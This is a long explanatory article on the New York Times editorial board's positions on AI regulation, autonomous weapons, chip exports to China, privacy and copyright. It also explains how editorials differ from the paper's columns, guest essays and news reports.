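# The New York Times editorial board on AI regulation and copyright

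## Who speaks for The New York Times in an editorial?

The New York Times publishes unsigned articles called editorials, which give the opinion of the newspaper as an institution. Their byline reads "The Editorial Board", after the group of opinion journalists who write them. The board has taken positions on artificial intelligence (AI) issues including autonomous weapons, the sale of advanced chips to China, safety laws and copyright. The newspaper's owner, The New York Times Company, has a direct interest in the copyright question because it sued the AI developer OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023.

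Most of these disputes concern generative AI. Susarla, in *The Serious Risks of Trump’s Executive Order Curbing State Regulation of AI*, describes it as systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. Developers train these systems by using very large quantities of text or other data to adjust the numbers inside a model until its output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

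The Times publishes many opinion pieces on AI regulation and copyright by people who don't speak for its editorial board. Since December 2025, a senator, a former Air Force secretary and the heads of an investment firm have all called for AI regulation in its opinion pages.

### The board and its editors

Kathleen Kingsbury has run the Opinion department since 2020. She oversees the editorial board, guest essays, columnists and letters to the editor, according to *Kathleen Kingsbury*, her speaker biography for the journalism conference ISOJ. The board is now a small part of the department. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026) puts the staff at about 200. Two decades earlier, the department had about fifty employees, essentially the columnists and the board.

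In February 2025 Kingsbury appointed David Leonhardt, until then the anchor of the newsletter The Morning, to oversee the writing and editing of editorials. *Leonhardt returns to NY Times opinion as editorial director* (Roush, 2025) reprints her memo to staff. In it she conceded that an editorial board "can seem old-fashioned" and that some publications had retreated from having one, but said that she and the publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, had "chosen to do the opposite". By August 2026 CJR was calling Matthew Rose, who was already on Kingsbury's leadership team when Leonhardt arrived, the editorial director of Opinion. The title alone does not show whether Rose or Leonhardt is now responsible for editorials.

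The board's membership is even harder to establish. Semafor's *The New York Times shakes up its opinion desk* (March 2025) reported that Kingsbury, her deputy Patrick Healy and Sulzberger were considering a board with fewer people who wrote only editorials and more involvement from other Opinion editors. The paper had offered its then editorial writers, including Mara Gay, Brent Staples, Jesse Wegman and Farah Stockman, buyouts or other jobs at the Times. Older biographies are therefore weak evidence of who sits on the board today. PopTech's undated *Alex Kingsbury*, for example, lists its subject as a member since 2018.

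The Times prints a short note under the byline saying that the editorial board's views rest on "expertise, research, debate and certain longstanding values". Taibbi and Medina (2022), in *The New York Times Editorial Board's Creepy Avengers Fantasy*, quote the note to mock it as a claim to ageless wisdom beyond that of ordinary staff. The grander parts of the note do invite mockery, but the claim of "research" has some substance. The New York Times has advertised for a correspondent to "report and write editorials" on public policy, so the writers are supposed to do their own reporting. For its 2020 presidential primary endorsement, the board interviewed the candidates and released the transcripts.

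Kingsbury told Maher (2023), in *New York Times opinion editor*, that the board was "unapologetically liberal", meaning liberal in the classic sense, not progressive. She said its longstanding values come partly from precedent and are "set in conversation between me and the publisher". She did not describe a vote in that interview, in the 2025 memo or in her conversation with CJR. This suggests that editorials are shaped more by an editing hierarchy than by a tally of members' opinions, and some members may disagree with parts of an editorial.

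### The firewall and the publisher

The note under the byline also says the board "is separate from the newsroom". Kingsbury told CJR that the two are kept separate so that reporters don't have to answer for the Opinion section's views and Opinion can argue without worrying about access to sources. She told Maher that even when Opinion is about to break a major story, "the news side doesn't get a heads up".

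The firewall between the newsroom and the Opinion department has exceptions. In 2022 the Taliban protested against an Opinion video about revenge killings in Afghanistan, and the department spent three weeks reviewing how it had made the film. It invited senior newsroom editors to join the review, which CJR calls a rare breach of the firewall. Staff also move between the two departments. Leonhardt came over from the newsroom, and the longtime head of Opinion video recently left to run the paper's bureau in São Paulo. Neither kind of exception gives reporters a say in what an editorial argues.

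The board has no comparable separation from the publisher. Kingsbury reports to Sulzberger, not to Joe Kahn, the executive editor who leads the news side. Sulzberger has been publisher since 2018 and chairman of the company since 2021, according to The New York Times Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). He oversees both newsroom and company operations, according to *A.G. Sulzberger*, a profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected him in 2025. However, the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, has primary responsibility for strategy and business operations.

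Sulzberger is also one of eight trustees of the Ochs-Sulzberger family trust. The trust holds 94.6 percent of the company's Class B stock, which elects nine of the thirteen directors. The trustees can act only when six of the eight agree, so Sulzberger does not control the company alone. The trust's declared purpose is to preserve the Times as "an independent newspaper, entirely fearless, free of ulterior influence".

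So the chairman of the company suing OpenAI and Microsoft also helps set the values from which the editorial board argues. That is a good reason to ask whether editorials on copyright serve the company's interest, but it is far from proof that they do. The influence on record concerns the board's values, its staffing and how often it publishes. Sulzberger does not approve or rewrite an editorial in any of these accounts. The closest example is a narrow procedure that Kingsbury described to Maher. When an Opinion piece might put Times journalists in danger, she, Sulzberger and a company lawyer, David McCraw, decide whether to warn the newsroom in advance.

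### Five voices under one name

Besides editorials, four other kinds of text reach the public as "the Times".

Staff columns are signed, and the columnist is responsible for the argument. In December 2025, the columnist Michelle Goldberg predicted a movement against AI and asked which party would lead it. Picciano (2025), in *An Anti-AI Movement Is Coming. Which Party Will Lead It?*, correctly introduced the piece to blog readers as hers. The Times has more than a dozen staff columnists. Many are former reporters who still travel and interview people, so a column can look much like news.

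Guest essays, which the paper used to call op-eds, come from outside writers. Opinion publishes about two dozen a week. Kingsbury estimated in 2023 that it received at least 1,000 pitches a day. She named three conditions for publication: the piece must be accurate, it must not be hate speech, and its author must have no conflict of interest. Guest essays don't have to agree with the board, and Kingsbury tells her staff that they will run pieces they disagree with.

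News reports come from the newsroom, which is separate from the editorial board, but they can still contain pointed language. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws* (2025), a New York Times news report, described it as "a win for tech companies" that had lobbied against regulation. The phrase is a reporter's account of who gained from the order, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a position on the order.

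Company statements give the position of the business and are not editorials. They include the proxy statement, court filings in the copyright case, and the letter to shareholders that Kopit Levien and Sulzberger signed in The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report*. A speech by the publisher, such as the one Sulzberger gave in June 2026, is not an editorial either.

The Times sets opinion headlines in their own typeface. CJR thinks this cue is too subtle for the casual reader, while a Times spokesperson told the magazine that opinion journalism appears "clearly labeled as such". Both may be right, but the "Opinion" label covers editorials, columns and guest essays, so it distinguishes a piece from the newsroom's work without identifying whose opinion it is.

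### Four guest essays on AI

On 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed the order, the Times published *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump’s Next Move Could Upend That*, an essay by Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. She argued that nothing should override state AI laws until Congress had passed strong and enforceable federal standards. She cited a Tennessee law that gives artists control over AI replicas of their voices and likenesses, disclosure rules in Utah, and laws against deceptive political deepfakes in 28 states. She also noted that the Senate had already rejected a moratorium on such laws by 99 votes to 1.

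Klobuchar wrote as an interested party. She had led the effort to pass a federal law on intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and was sponsoring a bill on AI in high-risk settings. Her press release called the essay an op-ed, but a University of Michigan web listing gives the source simply as The New York Times (2025), which can lead readers to attribute her argument to the paper itself. The board did endorse Klobuchar, jointly with Elizabeth Warren, for the Democratic nomination in 2020, but that does not commit it to everything she wrote five years later.

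The headline of Frank Kendall's February 2026 essay, *What Both Anthropic and the Pentagon Get Wrong*, sounds like an institutional verdict. The essay is about a contract dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic wanted terms that would stop the military from using its model for widespread surveillance of Americans or for controlling autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain". The government replied that a contractor could insist only on lawful use. Kendall wanted Congress to pass strong AI regulation that would bind everyone equally.

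Kendall had been Air Force secretary under President Biden and was by then a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The legal blog Simple Justice replied on 27 February in *AI on the Pentagon's Precipice* (2026), expressing disappointment that his piece was not a robust defense of private enterprise. It rightly directed that criticism at Kendall rather than the editorial board. The same day, the Times published a news report on the dispute, *Pentagon Standoff Is a Decisive Moment* (Satariano and Barnes, 2026), which described a fight over a $200 million contract and a wider clash about who decides on safeguards. The Times had thus published two pieces on the dispute within the same week, neither of them by the board.

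The "we" in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), an essay of 4 May 2026, could be mistaken for the newspaper if quoted without the byline. In the headline it means the country, and in the opening sentence it means Ball and a co-author from the other party. The two had guided AI policy under different presidents. The essay said that AI already posed immediate risks to national security and called for a strategic blueprint that leaders of both parties could support. The board has also written about AI and national security, but that does not make the blueprint its policy.

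Many readers learned of the last case second-hand. In August 2026 Greg Jensen and Nir Bar Dea, who run the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, proposed a consumption tax on tokens, the units of data that an AI model processes and generates. The government would use the revenue to lower income taxes and buy stakes in leading AI companies, then distribute those stakes to all citizens. They also wanted strict safety rules for developing and using models, and said that current proposals on the public release of frontier models "do not go nearly far enough". Their urgency came from Bridgewater's own estimate that AI could displace 18 percent of current American jobs within five years.

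Jensen and Bar Dea disclosed that their firm invests in AI and would have to pay the taxes they recommended. The Salt Lake Tribune's *This is one of the most important policy decisions of our lifetime* reprints their essay with a credit to The New York Times under the illustration. The authors' names appear at the end, just before a note that the article first appeared in the Times. A reader who stopped early could think the Times had endorsed a token tax.

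### Checking the record

The byline is the first way to tell whether the editorial board wrote an article. If a paywall hides the article, another way is to check the Associated Press's "Editorial Roundup", which prints long excerpts from editorials in several newspapers and is republished by other news outlets. WTOP's *Editorial Roundup* (2026) has a long excerpt from the board's editorial of 27 July 2026 on chip exports, including the board's phrase "frontier A.I. models", followed by a link to the original. The link is useful for checking the date, which can differ between the roundup and the original's web address. In April 2024 ABC News' *Editorial Roundup* listed a Times editorial on military aid to Israel under 12 April, but the original's address has 13 April. You can't tell from the address who wrote a piece, because the chip editorial and Klobuchar's essay are both in the "opinion"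 section of the Times website.

An editorial's inclusion in the roundup is good evidence that the board took the position. But the series includes only a selection of editorials, so it can't show that the board never took a position or how many editorials the board published.

The board publishes fewer editorials than it used to. Editor & Publisher's *Jyoti Thottam named editorials editor* reproduces a memo in which the Times's Opinion leadership said it had "substantially reduced our cadence of editorializing" over six months, to save the institutional voice for the most important issues. The 2025 plan that Semafor described called for further cuts, on the theory that fewer and better editorials would attract more attention. Neither account gives a weekly or monthly number of editorials.

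There is also no published breakdown by subject, only examples. Wichita Liberty's *Article Summaries for November 2025* (2025) summarises an editorial that found the United States regressing under Trump on all twelve of the board's markers of democratic erosion. A roundup at iNFOnews from the same month includes a board editorial on access to abortion. National politics and Trump's conduct in office recur in these examples, and much of the chip editorial is also about his export policy. In August 2026, Kingsbury talked to CJR about the future of the whole Opinion section and raised two subjects, the threat to American democracy and the technological era that AI is bringing in.

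## What has the board said about AI weapons and chip exports to China?

In two editorials, published in December 2025 and July 2026, the board argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in military AI and in the chips that AI runs on. In December it also backed a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. In July it called for tighter export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of advanced chips to certain countries. Since then, talks on the treaty have stalled, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia has acknowledged that smugglers are getting its chips into China.

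### Building autonomous weapons and controlling them

The December editorial was part of "Overmatched", a series the board published over seven days from 8 December 2025. The series is named after the Overmatch brief, a classified Pentagon assessment of how a war with China over Taiwan would go. In the first instalment, The New York Times' *Overmatched* (2025), the board quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that in war games against China "we lose every time".

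The second instalment, The New York Times' *This is the future of war* (2025), appeared on 9 December. In it the board named three kinds of weapon that could change combat: drone swarms that find and kill targets with no human oversight, cyberweapons that can shut down power grids, and AI-designed bioweapons that kill only people with certain genes. It conceded that some of these would remain science fiction. The board introduced the bioweapon, the most speculative of the three, with a scene from a 2023 summit, which Mediaite's *Chinese Dictator Reportedly Scared America Could Design Disease to Target Him* reprints. A Chinese bodyguard sprayed every surface that President Xi Jinping had touched, apparently to destroy traces of his DNA. The scene is evidence of what Chinese officials fear, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a weapon.

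The case on drones is much stronger. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that summarised the editorial at length, described Chinese swarm tests and Russia's use in Ukraine of the V2U, a cheap drone that can apparently lock onto a target without a human control link. DroneXL itself cautioned that fully autonomous swarms were still in advanced testing. In *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, Project Ploughshares, a disarmament group with no reason to exaggerate an arms race, also reports several Chinese swarm tests and a "mothership" aircraft that can carry 100 autonomous drones.

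The board also discussed AI that armies already use. Project Maven, an American targeting system, has suggested targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen that US forces then destroyed. The board noted that Israeli surveillance systems in Gaza had reportedly mistaken civilians for combatants.

The board wrote that the Biden administration had imposed several safety controls on AI, including on its military use, and that Trump had reversed some of them and issued a directive to remove "barriers" to innovation. An important Pentagon directive, which has governed autonomy in weapons since 2012, remained in force under Trump. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

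The board wanted Congress to spend more on research into military technology and wanted Trump to bring in private industry. In the 12 December instalment, which iNFOnews carries in full, it urged the Pentagon to work faster with start-ups. Annual venture investment in defence technology had grown from $7 billion in 2015 to about $80 billion in 2025. The board admitted that companies don't always act in the national interest, citing Elon Musk, who limited the Ukrainian military's access to his Starlink satellites in 2022.

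Critics disagreed about whether the series was asking for a bigger military budget. CounterPunch's *The NYT Wants More Defense Spending* (2025) called it lobbying for one, while Slate's *This Newspaper Editorial Should Be Making Pentagon Leaders Sweat* (2025) read it as an argument that much of the existing budget is wasted. The board's words support both readings. It wrote that security depends "less on enormous new budgets than on wiser investments", but it also said that rebuilding the industrial base might need more money in the short term, and it suggested $150 billion for manufacturing capacity. In practice, this would redirect spending and also increase it for some years. From the right, The New York Sun's *Is the Times’ Chinese Triumphalism Fit To Print?* accused the board of taking Chinese boasts at face value.

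The board felt that events had proved it right. It pointed out in *The U.S. Military Was Losing Its Edge. After Iran, Everyone Knows It* (2026) that the United States spends more than 100 times as much on its military as Iran, yet Iran had taken control of the Strait of Hormuz and still threatened American allies with missiles and drones. The war is good evidence for the value of cheap weapons but weaker evidence for the value of autonomous ones, since a drone can be cheap without choosing its own targets.

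The most contested idea in the 9 December editorial is that the United States should "win the race to build autonomous weapons" while leading efforts to control them. The board did not think deterrence was enough, writing that the wars of the 20th century showed it often fails to prevent the catastrophic use of new weapons. One can also defend pursuing both goals as a bargaining strategy, since a country that has a weapon can offer to give it up.

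A rival can reason in the same way, and if each side insists on being ahead before it accepts limits, neither will accept them. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay on autonomous weapons, adds that arms races are very easy to lose and very difficult to win. Small Wars Journal (2026) objects from the opposite direction, arguing that limits matter only when they come with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating. Verification is especially hard for autonomous weapons because the same drone may wait for a human's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. An inspector therefore learns little by counting drones.

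### The treaty and its deadline

The board joined the United Nations secretary general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It wanted limits on the types of target, including a ban on using the weapons where civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wanted humans to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

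Favakeh, writing for the media watchdog Fairness and Accuracy In Reporting (FAIR), objected that these terms fall far short of the recommendation by Guterres and the Red Cross to ban all autonomous weapons used to attack humans.

He is right about the ban. In a joint appeal in October 2023, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that "we must not cross". In 2021, the Red Cross had asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, prohibit those that target people, and regulate the rest. The regulations it proposed were limits on targets, use only away from civilians, human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation. The board's terms follow those regulations almost word for word but leave out the two prohibitions.

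On a battlefield with no civilians, the board's terms would let a supervised swarm hunt soldiers, while the Red Cross's would not. The board said it was joining the wider call, and a generous reader could take that to cover the prohibitions too. But a ban on targeting people would rule out much of what makes a swarm attractive to militaries, and the board wanted the United States to win the race to build such weapons.

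The 2026 deadline can no longer be met. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force. They have until 2028 to do so, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

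Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing a Guardian report, put the final number above 100 and named seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

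Mills lists the United States with Russia and Israel as an opponent of a binding treaty. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, and that Hegseth followed in January 2026 with a plan to speed up the military's use of AI. The board wanted the United States to win the AI arms race and also lead the effort for a treaty, but the administration has embraced only the first goal.

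Supporters of a treaty could go ahead without the major powers. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* quotes a Human Rights Watch expert who points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions and argues that powers that object to new law eventually abide by it. That claim is hard to accept, because Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has mined large areas of Ukraine, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it.

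### The case for chip controls

On 8 December, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip. The board called this "a mistake" in its 9 December editorial, and made its full argument on 27 July 2026, in the editorial that WTOP carries.

China has far more people than the United States, including scientists, and abundant electricity for data centres, but its best chips remain well behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best publicly available line, and also behind the H200. The board therefore called chips China's "main choke point". It quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Premier Li Qiang had also said that a shortage of chips and computing power was slowing AI development. Both men would like the bans lifted, so their complaints are better evidence that the controls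 hurt China than of how much they hurt it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese access to H200s would cut America's 2026 lead over China in AI computing power from about tenfold to about fivefold. A Washington Post editorial of December 2025, also on iNFOnews, cited the estimate, which would have helped the Times board here.

The board used Mythos, an Anthropic model that many experts consider a cybersecurity threat to governments, companies and individuals, as an example of why the lead matters. Anthropic gave it only to some government agencies and a small number of companies, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. Firefox's developers said Mythos helped them fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The board asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had obtained such a model first. Hackers linked to China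 have already broken into US government systems, and a group known as Volt Typhoon has tried to plant malware in American water and electricity systems.

The example is a good argument that even a short lead has value, because defenders can use the time. But the benefit depended on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as well as on the company being American. A less careful American company could have made the same tool available to hackers everywhere. The board also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling export controls "existentially important", without adding that Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrain. The board pointed out Nvidia's commercial interest and should have mentioned Amodei's too.

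The board's recommendations went beyond keeping the existing rules:

- **H200:** Regulators should approve no sales unless they become confident that the chips would not strengthen China's AI. Since the H200 beats anything China makes, this is close to a ban.
- **Blackwell and Rubin:** The ban on Blackwell should stay and should extend to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.
- **Offshore data centres:** The administration should close the loophole that lets China benefit from advanced chips in countries outside the controls, such as Malaysia and Singapore.
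- **Enforcement:** The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, should get more money and staff to track American-made chips.
- **Alliances:** Trump should stop damaging relations with Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies the United States needs to turn its designs into chips.

The last of these repeats a theme of the December series. *To Outbuild China, America Needs Friends* (2025) argued that the United States can match China's manufacturing capacity only with its allies. The argument is even stronger for chips, since an American ban on selling chipmaking equipment achieves little if Dutch or Japanese firms can still sell it.

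### Nvidia's counterargument

Nvidia and other critics say that export controls push China to build its own chip industry instead of staying dependent on American products. The board replied that China's leaders already want their own industry and lack only the technical ability, and that selling them the best chips would help them develop their own.

The first part of this reply is convincing. According to the board, no H200 sales had gone through by late July, although Trump had allowed them. The board thought China was holding out for Nvidia's best chips. Beijing may also have been protecting its own chipmakers. Either way, offering China Nvidia's second-best chips did not make it a dependent customer.

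The second part is weaker, because owning a chip doesn't give a company the means to manufacture it. The Washington Post's editorial attributed China's shortfall to Western restrictions on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. That supports the board's wish to keep chipmaking equipment out of China. The better reason to withhold the chips themselves is what China could do with the computing power.

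The board also compared chips to nuclear technology, noting that during the Cold War Washington did not try, by giving the Soviet Union that technology, to keep it from building its own weapons. The comparison shows that selling a dangerous technology is an odd way to contain it. But the comparison is loose, because a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while companies buy AI chips by the thousand for ordinary business and rent them out over the internet. Washington's refusal also delayed the Soviets by a few years, and they tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American programme.

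A closer precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other civilian goods with military uses to the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers copied IBM machines, but their computers still lagged behind Western ones. This history is more favorable to the board's position than the nuclear precedent, though it also suggests that controls depend on allies enforcing them.

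### What Moonshot's model shows

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a new model on 16 July 2026, eleven days before the editorial. The board said the model matched Anthropic's best publicly available model in some respects but was weaker overall. The board presented this as a sign that the race had narrowed and that the United States needed to protect its lead.

A sceptic could draw the opposite lesson. Presidents of both parties had restricted chip sales to China for years, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, had nearly caught up anyway. If chips are the main choke point, that should have been harder.

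The board's answer relied on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had illicitly gained access to Nvidia technology in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot's model is evidence that Chinese developers still need American hardware and can evade the controls. That would be a strong argument for better enforcement and a weaker one for new bans. If he is wrong, Moonshot got close with chips it could obtain legally, and the case for controls is weaker. The board called the accusation telling but offered no evidence for it beyond Kratsios's word.

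One model isn't enough to show whether export controls work. The controls limit how many chips a country has, which affects how many experiments its companies can run and how many users they can serve, as well as how good their best model is. Measuring the effect would mean comparing what Moonshot built with what it would have built with unlimited access to Blackwell chips, which nobody can observe. Moonshot's progress is still evidence against the hope that controls alone will keep China far behind.

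### Smuggling and licensing since July

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some support to the board's argument about loopholes on 3 December 2026. He told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

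The senators' questions partly overlapped with the editorial. They asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, one of the two countries the board had named (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman describes worries in Congress that Chinese companies buy restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and remotely use chips located abroad.

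These problems need different remedies. More staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security could help find missing chips. Tracking helps much less when a chip sits lawfully in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer rents it over the internet. To stop that, regulators would need to know who is using the chips as well as where they are. The board called for the loophole to be fixed but did not explain how.

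Huang's admission also weakens Nvidia's own case. If Chinese buyers still smuggle its chips after years of controls, domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute. The admission alone does not establish the scale of the smuggling, and therefore how far it has undermined the controls.

Licensing policy is still in dispute. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. In July, the board left regulators some room to approve H200 sales. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, has taken a harder line, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

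## What has the board said about AI safety laws, technology platforms and copyright?

The board's clearest positions on domestic technology law concern privacy and copyright, and they predate ChatGPT. In 2011 it asked Congress to let people opt out of online tracking, and by 2021 it wanted companies to get permission before tracking them. It wanted Congress to help copyright owners stop piracy, but it opposed longer copyright terms and bills that would let owners punish a website without a court order. It is unclear whether the board supports any particular AI safety law.

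### AI safety laws

The main American AI safety laws come from the states. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, the same month President Trump issued his order against state AI laws.

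Searches for board editorials on AI regulation in general, on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and on chatbots and children found only the July 2026 editorial on chips. The searches did not specifically cover the three state bills, federal attempts to block state AI laws, or generative AI and copyright. They also left out antitrust, TikTok, children's use of social media, Google's book scanning and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The board may have written about any of these, so these searches do not establish its position on them.

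The December 2025 editorial on weapons comes closest to the subject. Its remark about Trump's reversal of Biden-era safety controls suggests some unease about deregulation, but the board could regret the loss of those controls and still dislike SB 53.

The same editorial is somewhat relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and the administration, although it appeared two months before they broke with each other. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use, the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and blacklisted it from federal contracting. The board's demand for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons is close to one of those limits, but the board wanted governments to set the limit by treaty, while Anthropic wanted to set it by contract. Someone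 who favours the limit could still agree with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who objected to letting private companies set the military's rules.

### Privacy

In *A Push for Online Privacy* (2011), the board wanted Congress to act on a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommendation to let consumers opt out of all online tracking. Companies could still track people who didn't object. Lawmakers had proposed about a dozen privacy bills that year, but the board thought Congress was "stuck in a partisan rut" and found it reassuring that the FTC, at least, was working on the problem.

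By 2019 the board no longer thought user consent was enough to protect privacy. It made this case in an editorial of 3 February, "How Silicon Valley Puts the 'Con' in Consent". *On identifying the 'con' in consent*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeats the board's figure that the average person would need 76 working days to read all the privacy policies they agree to in a year. The board called such consent uninformed and non-negotiated, and said it could not replace robust protections. IAPP labels the piece an op-ed, but a letter the Times printed on 14 February correctly cites it as an editorial.

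The letter came from the Internet Association (2019), a trade group for internet companies. The group said that people can change their privacy settings in fewer than five clicks, and that few shops give customers as much control over their information. It added that airlines, car insurers and gyms have long contracts too. The point about control is fair. The comparison with gyms is weaker, because the board was complaining about how many policies a person has to accept, and a new gym member signs only one contract. Changing privacy settings also becomes tedious when a person has to do it on two hundred services, even if each takes fewer than five clicks.

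*Total Surveillance Is Not What America Signed Up For* points out that opening a stranger's junk mail is a federal crime and that the government needs a warrant to request a mobile phone's location data. Yet companies can track the precise movements of hundreds of millions of Americans and sell the records to anyone who can pay. The comparison with mail is stronger than the one with the government, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches restrains the state, not private firms. Congress made it a crime for anyone to open another person's letter, and it could protect location data in a similar way.

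The board set out a fuller plan in *America, Your Privacy Settings Are All Wrong* (March 2021), which West Hawaii Today reprinted. It now wanted an opt-in system, in which companies may collect personal data only after the person agrees, except for data a product needs to work. Virginia had just passed a law, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, that required consent for the most sensitive details, such as religion and location, but let companies collect other data until a customer objected. Washington State's legislature was considering a similar bill, and even California's recently strengthened law relied on opting out.

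The board's main reason was that people rarely change default settings. Many companies also bury the controls deep in their websites, and a choice made on one site most likely doesn't bind the company's affiliates. Nobody can opt out of every company individually. The board quoted Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who said that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of companies could have data on one person.

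The board welcomed Apple's plan to make apps ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites, and called Facebook's campaign against the plan desperate. After Apple made the change, Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. This gives the board's position some support, because a loss that large makes sense only if a great many people refuse tracking when apps have to ask. But it also counts against the board's claim that free websites don't really need such highly targeted advertising. The board said there was evidence for that claim but did not describe it.

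An opt-in law has a weakness that the board had already identified in 2019, which is that people agree to things without reading them. In 2021 it conceded that anyone who sees enough consent requests will click "yes" to make them stop. Europe's privacy rules, which it suggested as a possible guide, have in practice produced a great many such requests. The board therefore asked for more than consent:

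- a single control, for example in the browser, that would stop collection by every company at once
- strong enforcement against misleading or disruptive pop-ups
- a right to request one's data from a company and have it deleted or kept off the market
- limits on how widely a website can pass personal data to other websites

The browser control is the best of these ideas, because people would make one decision instead of hundreds. The limits on sharing would protect even people who click "yes" to everything.

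The New York Times Company sells digital advertising and collects data about its readers, so the law the board wanted would apply to its own employer. The board should have mentioned this. Still, it was asking for a rule that could cost the company money. The amount is uncertain, because a newspaper with millions of subscribers already has a good deal of data about its readers and needs outside trackers less than most websites do.

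The 2021 editorial is poor evidence that the board would want the federal government to block state AI laws. The board did complain that, without a federal privacy law, the states had produced a "confusing jumble of laws and policies" that companies found difficult to comply with. AI companies now make much the same complaint when they ask Congress to override state AI laws. But the board worried more that the state privacy laws were too friendly to business, and it wanted a federal law to be stricter than most of them. It did not say whether that law should also override even stricter state laws.

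### Copyright terms

The board published *The Coming of Copyright Perpetuity* on 16 January 2003, the day after the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a longer copyright term. Congress had extended the term in 1998 to an artist's life plus 70 years, or 95 years for corporate-owned copyrights. Eric Eldred, who published old books online, had challenged the extension, arguing that it exceeded Congress's constitutional power to grant copyright for "limited times".

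The board accepted that the decision might make "constitutional sense" but thought it served the public badly. It argued that artists and corporate owners deserve a property interest in their work, but that the public has "an equally strong interest" in seeing copyright lapse and works enter the public domain, where anyone can use them without paying. In an editorial quoted by Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, the board similarly weighed the interest of copyright holders "against the rights of everyone else".

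The board was wrong to predict that the ruling probably marked "the birth of copyright perpetuity", with Congress extending the term again whenever valuable copyrights were about to expire. The fear was reasonable in 2003, since Congress had lengthened copyright eleven times in forty years, but it has not done so again. American works published in 1923 became free to use in January 2019, and the earliest Mickey Mouse films followed five years later.

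The 1998 copyright extension covered old newspaper articles as well as Disney cartoons, so here too the board opposed a rule that benefited its employer. The benefit was small, though, because a news report is worth very little after 75 years.

In this editorial, the board defended the use of works whose copyright had expired. It credited the creative ferment of the time partly to the ability to draw freely on "the entire creative output of humanity". That phrase could appeal to an AI developer because it sounds much like a description of training data, but most of what a newspaper has put on the internet will stay in copyright for decades.

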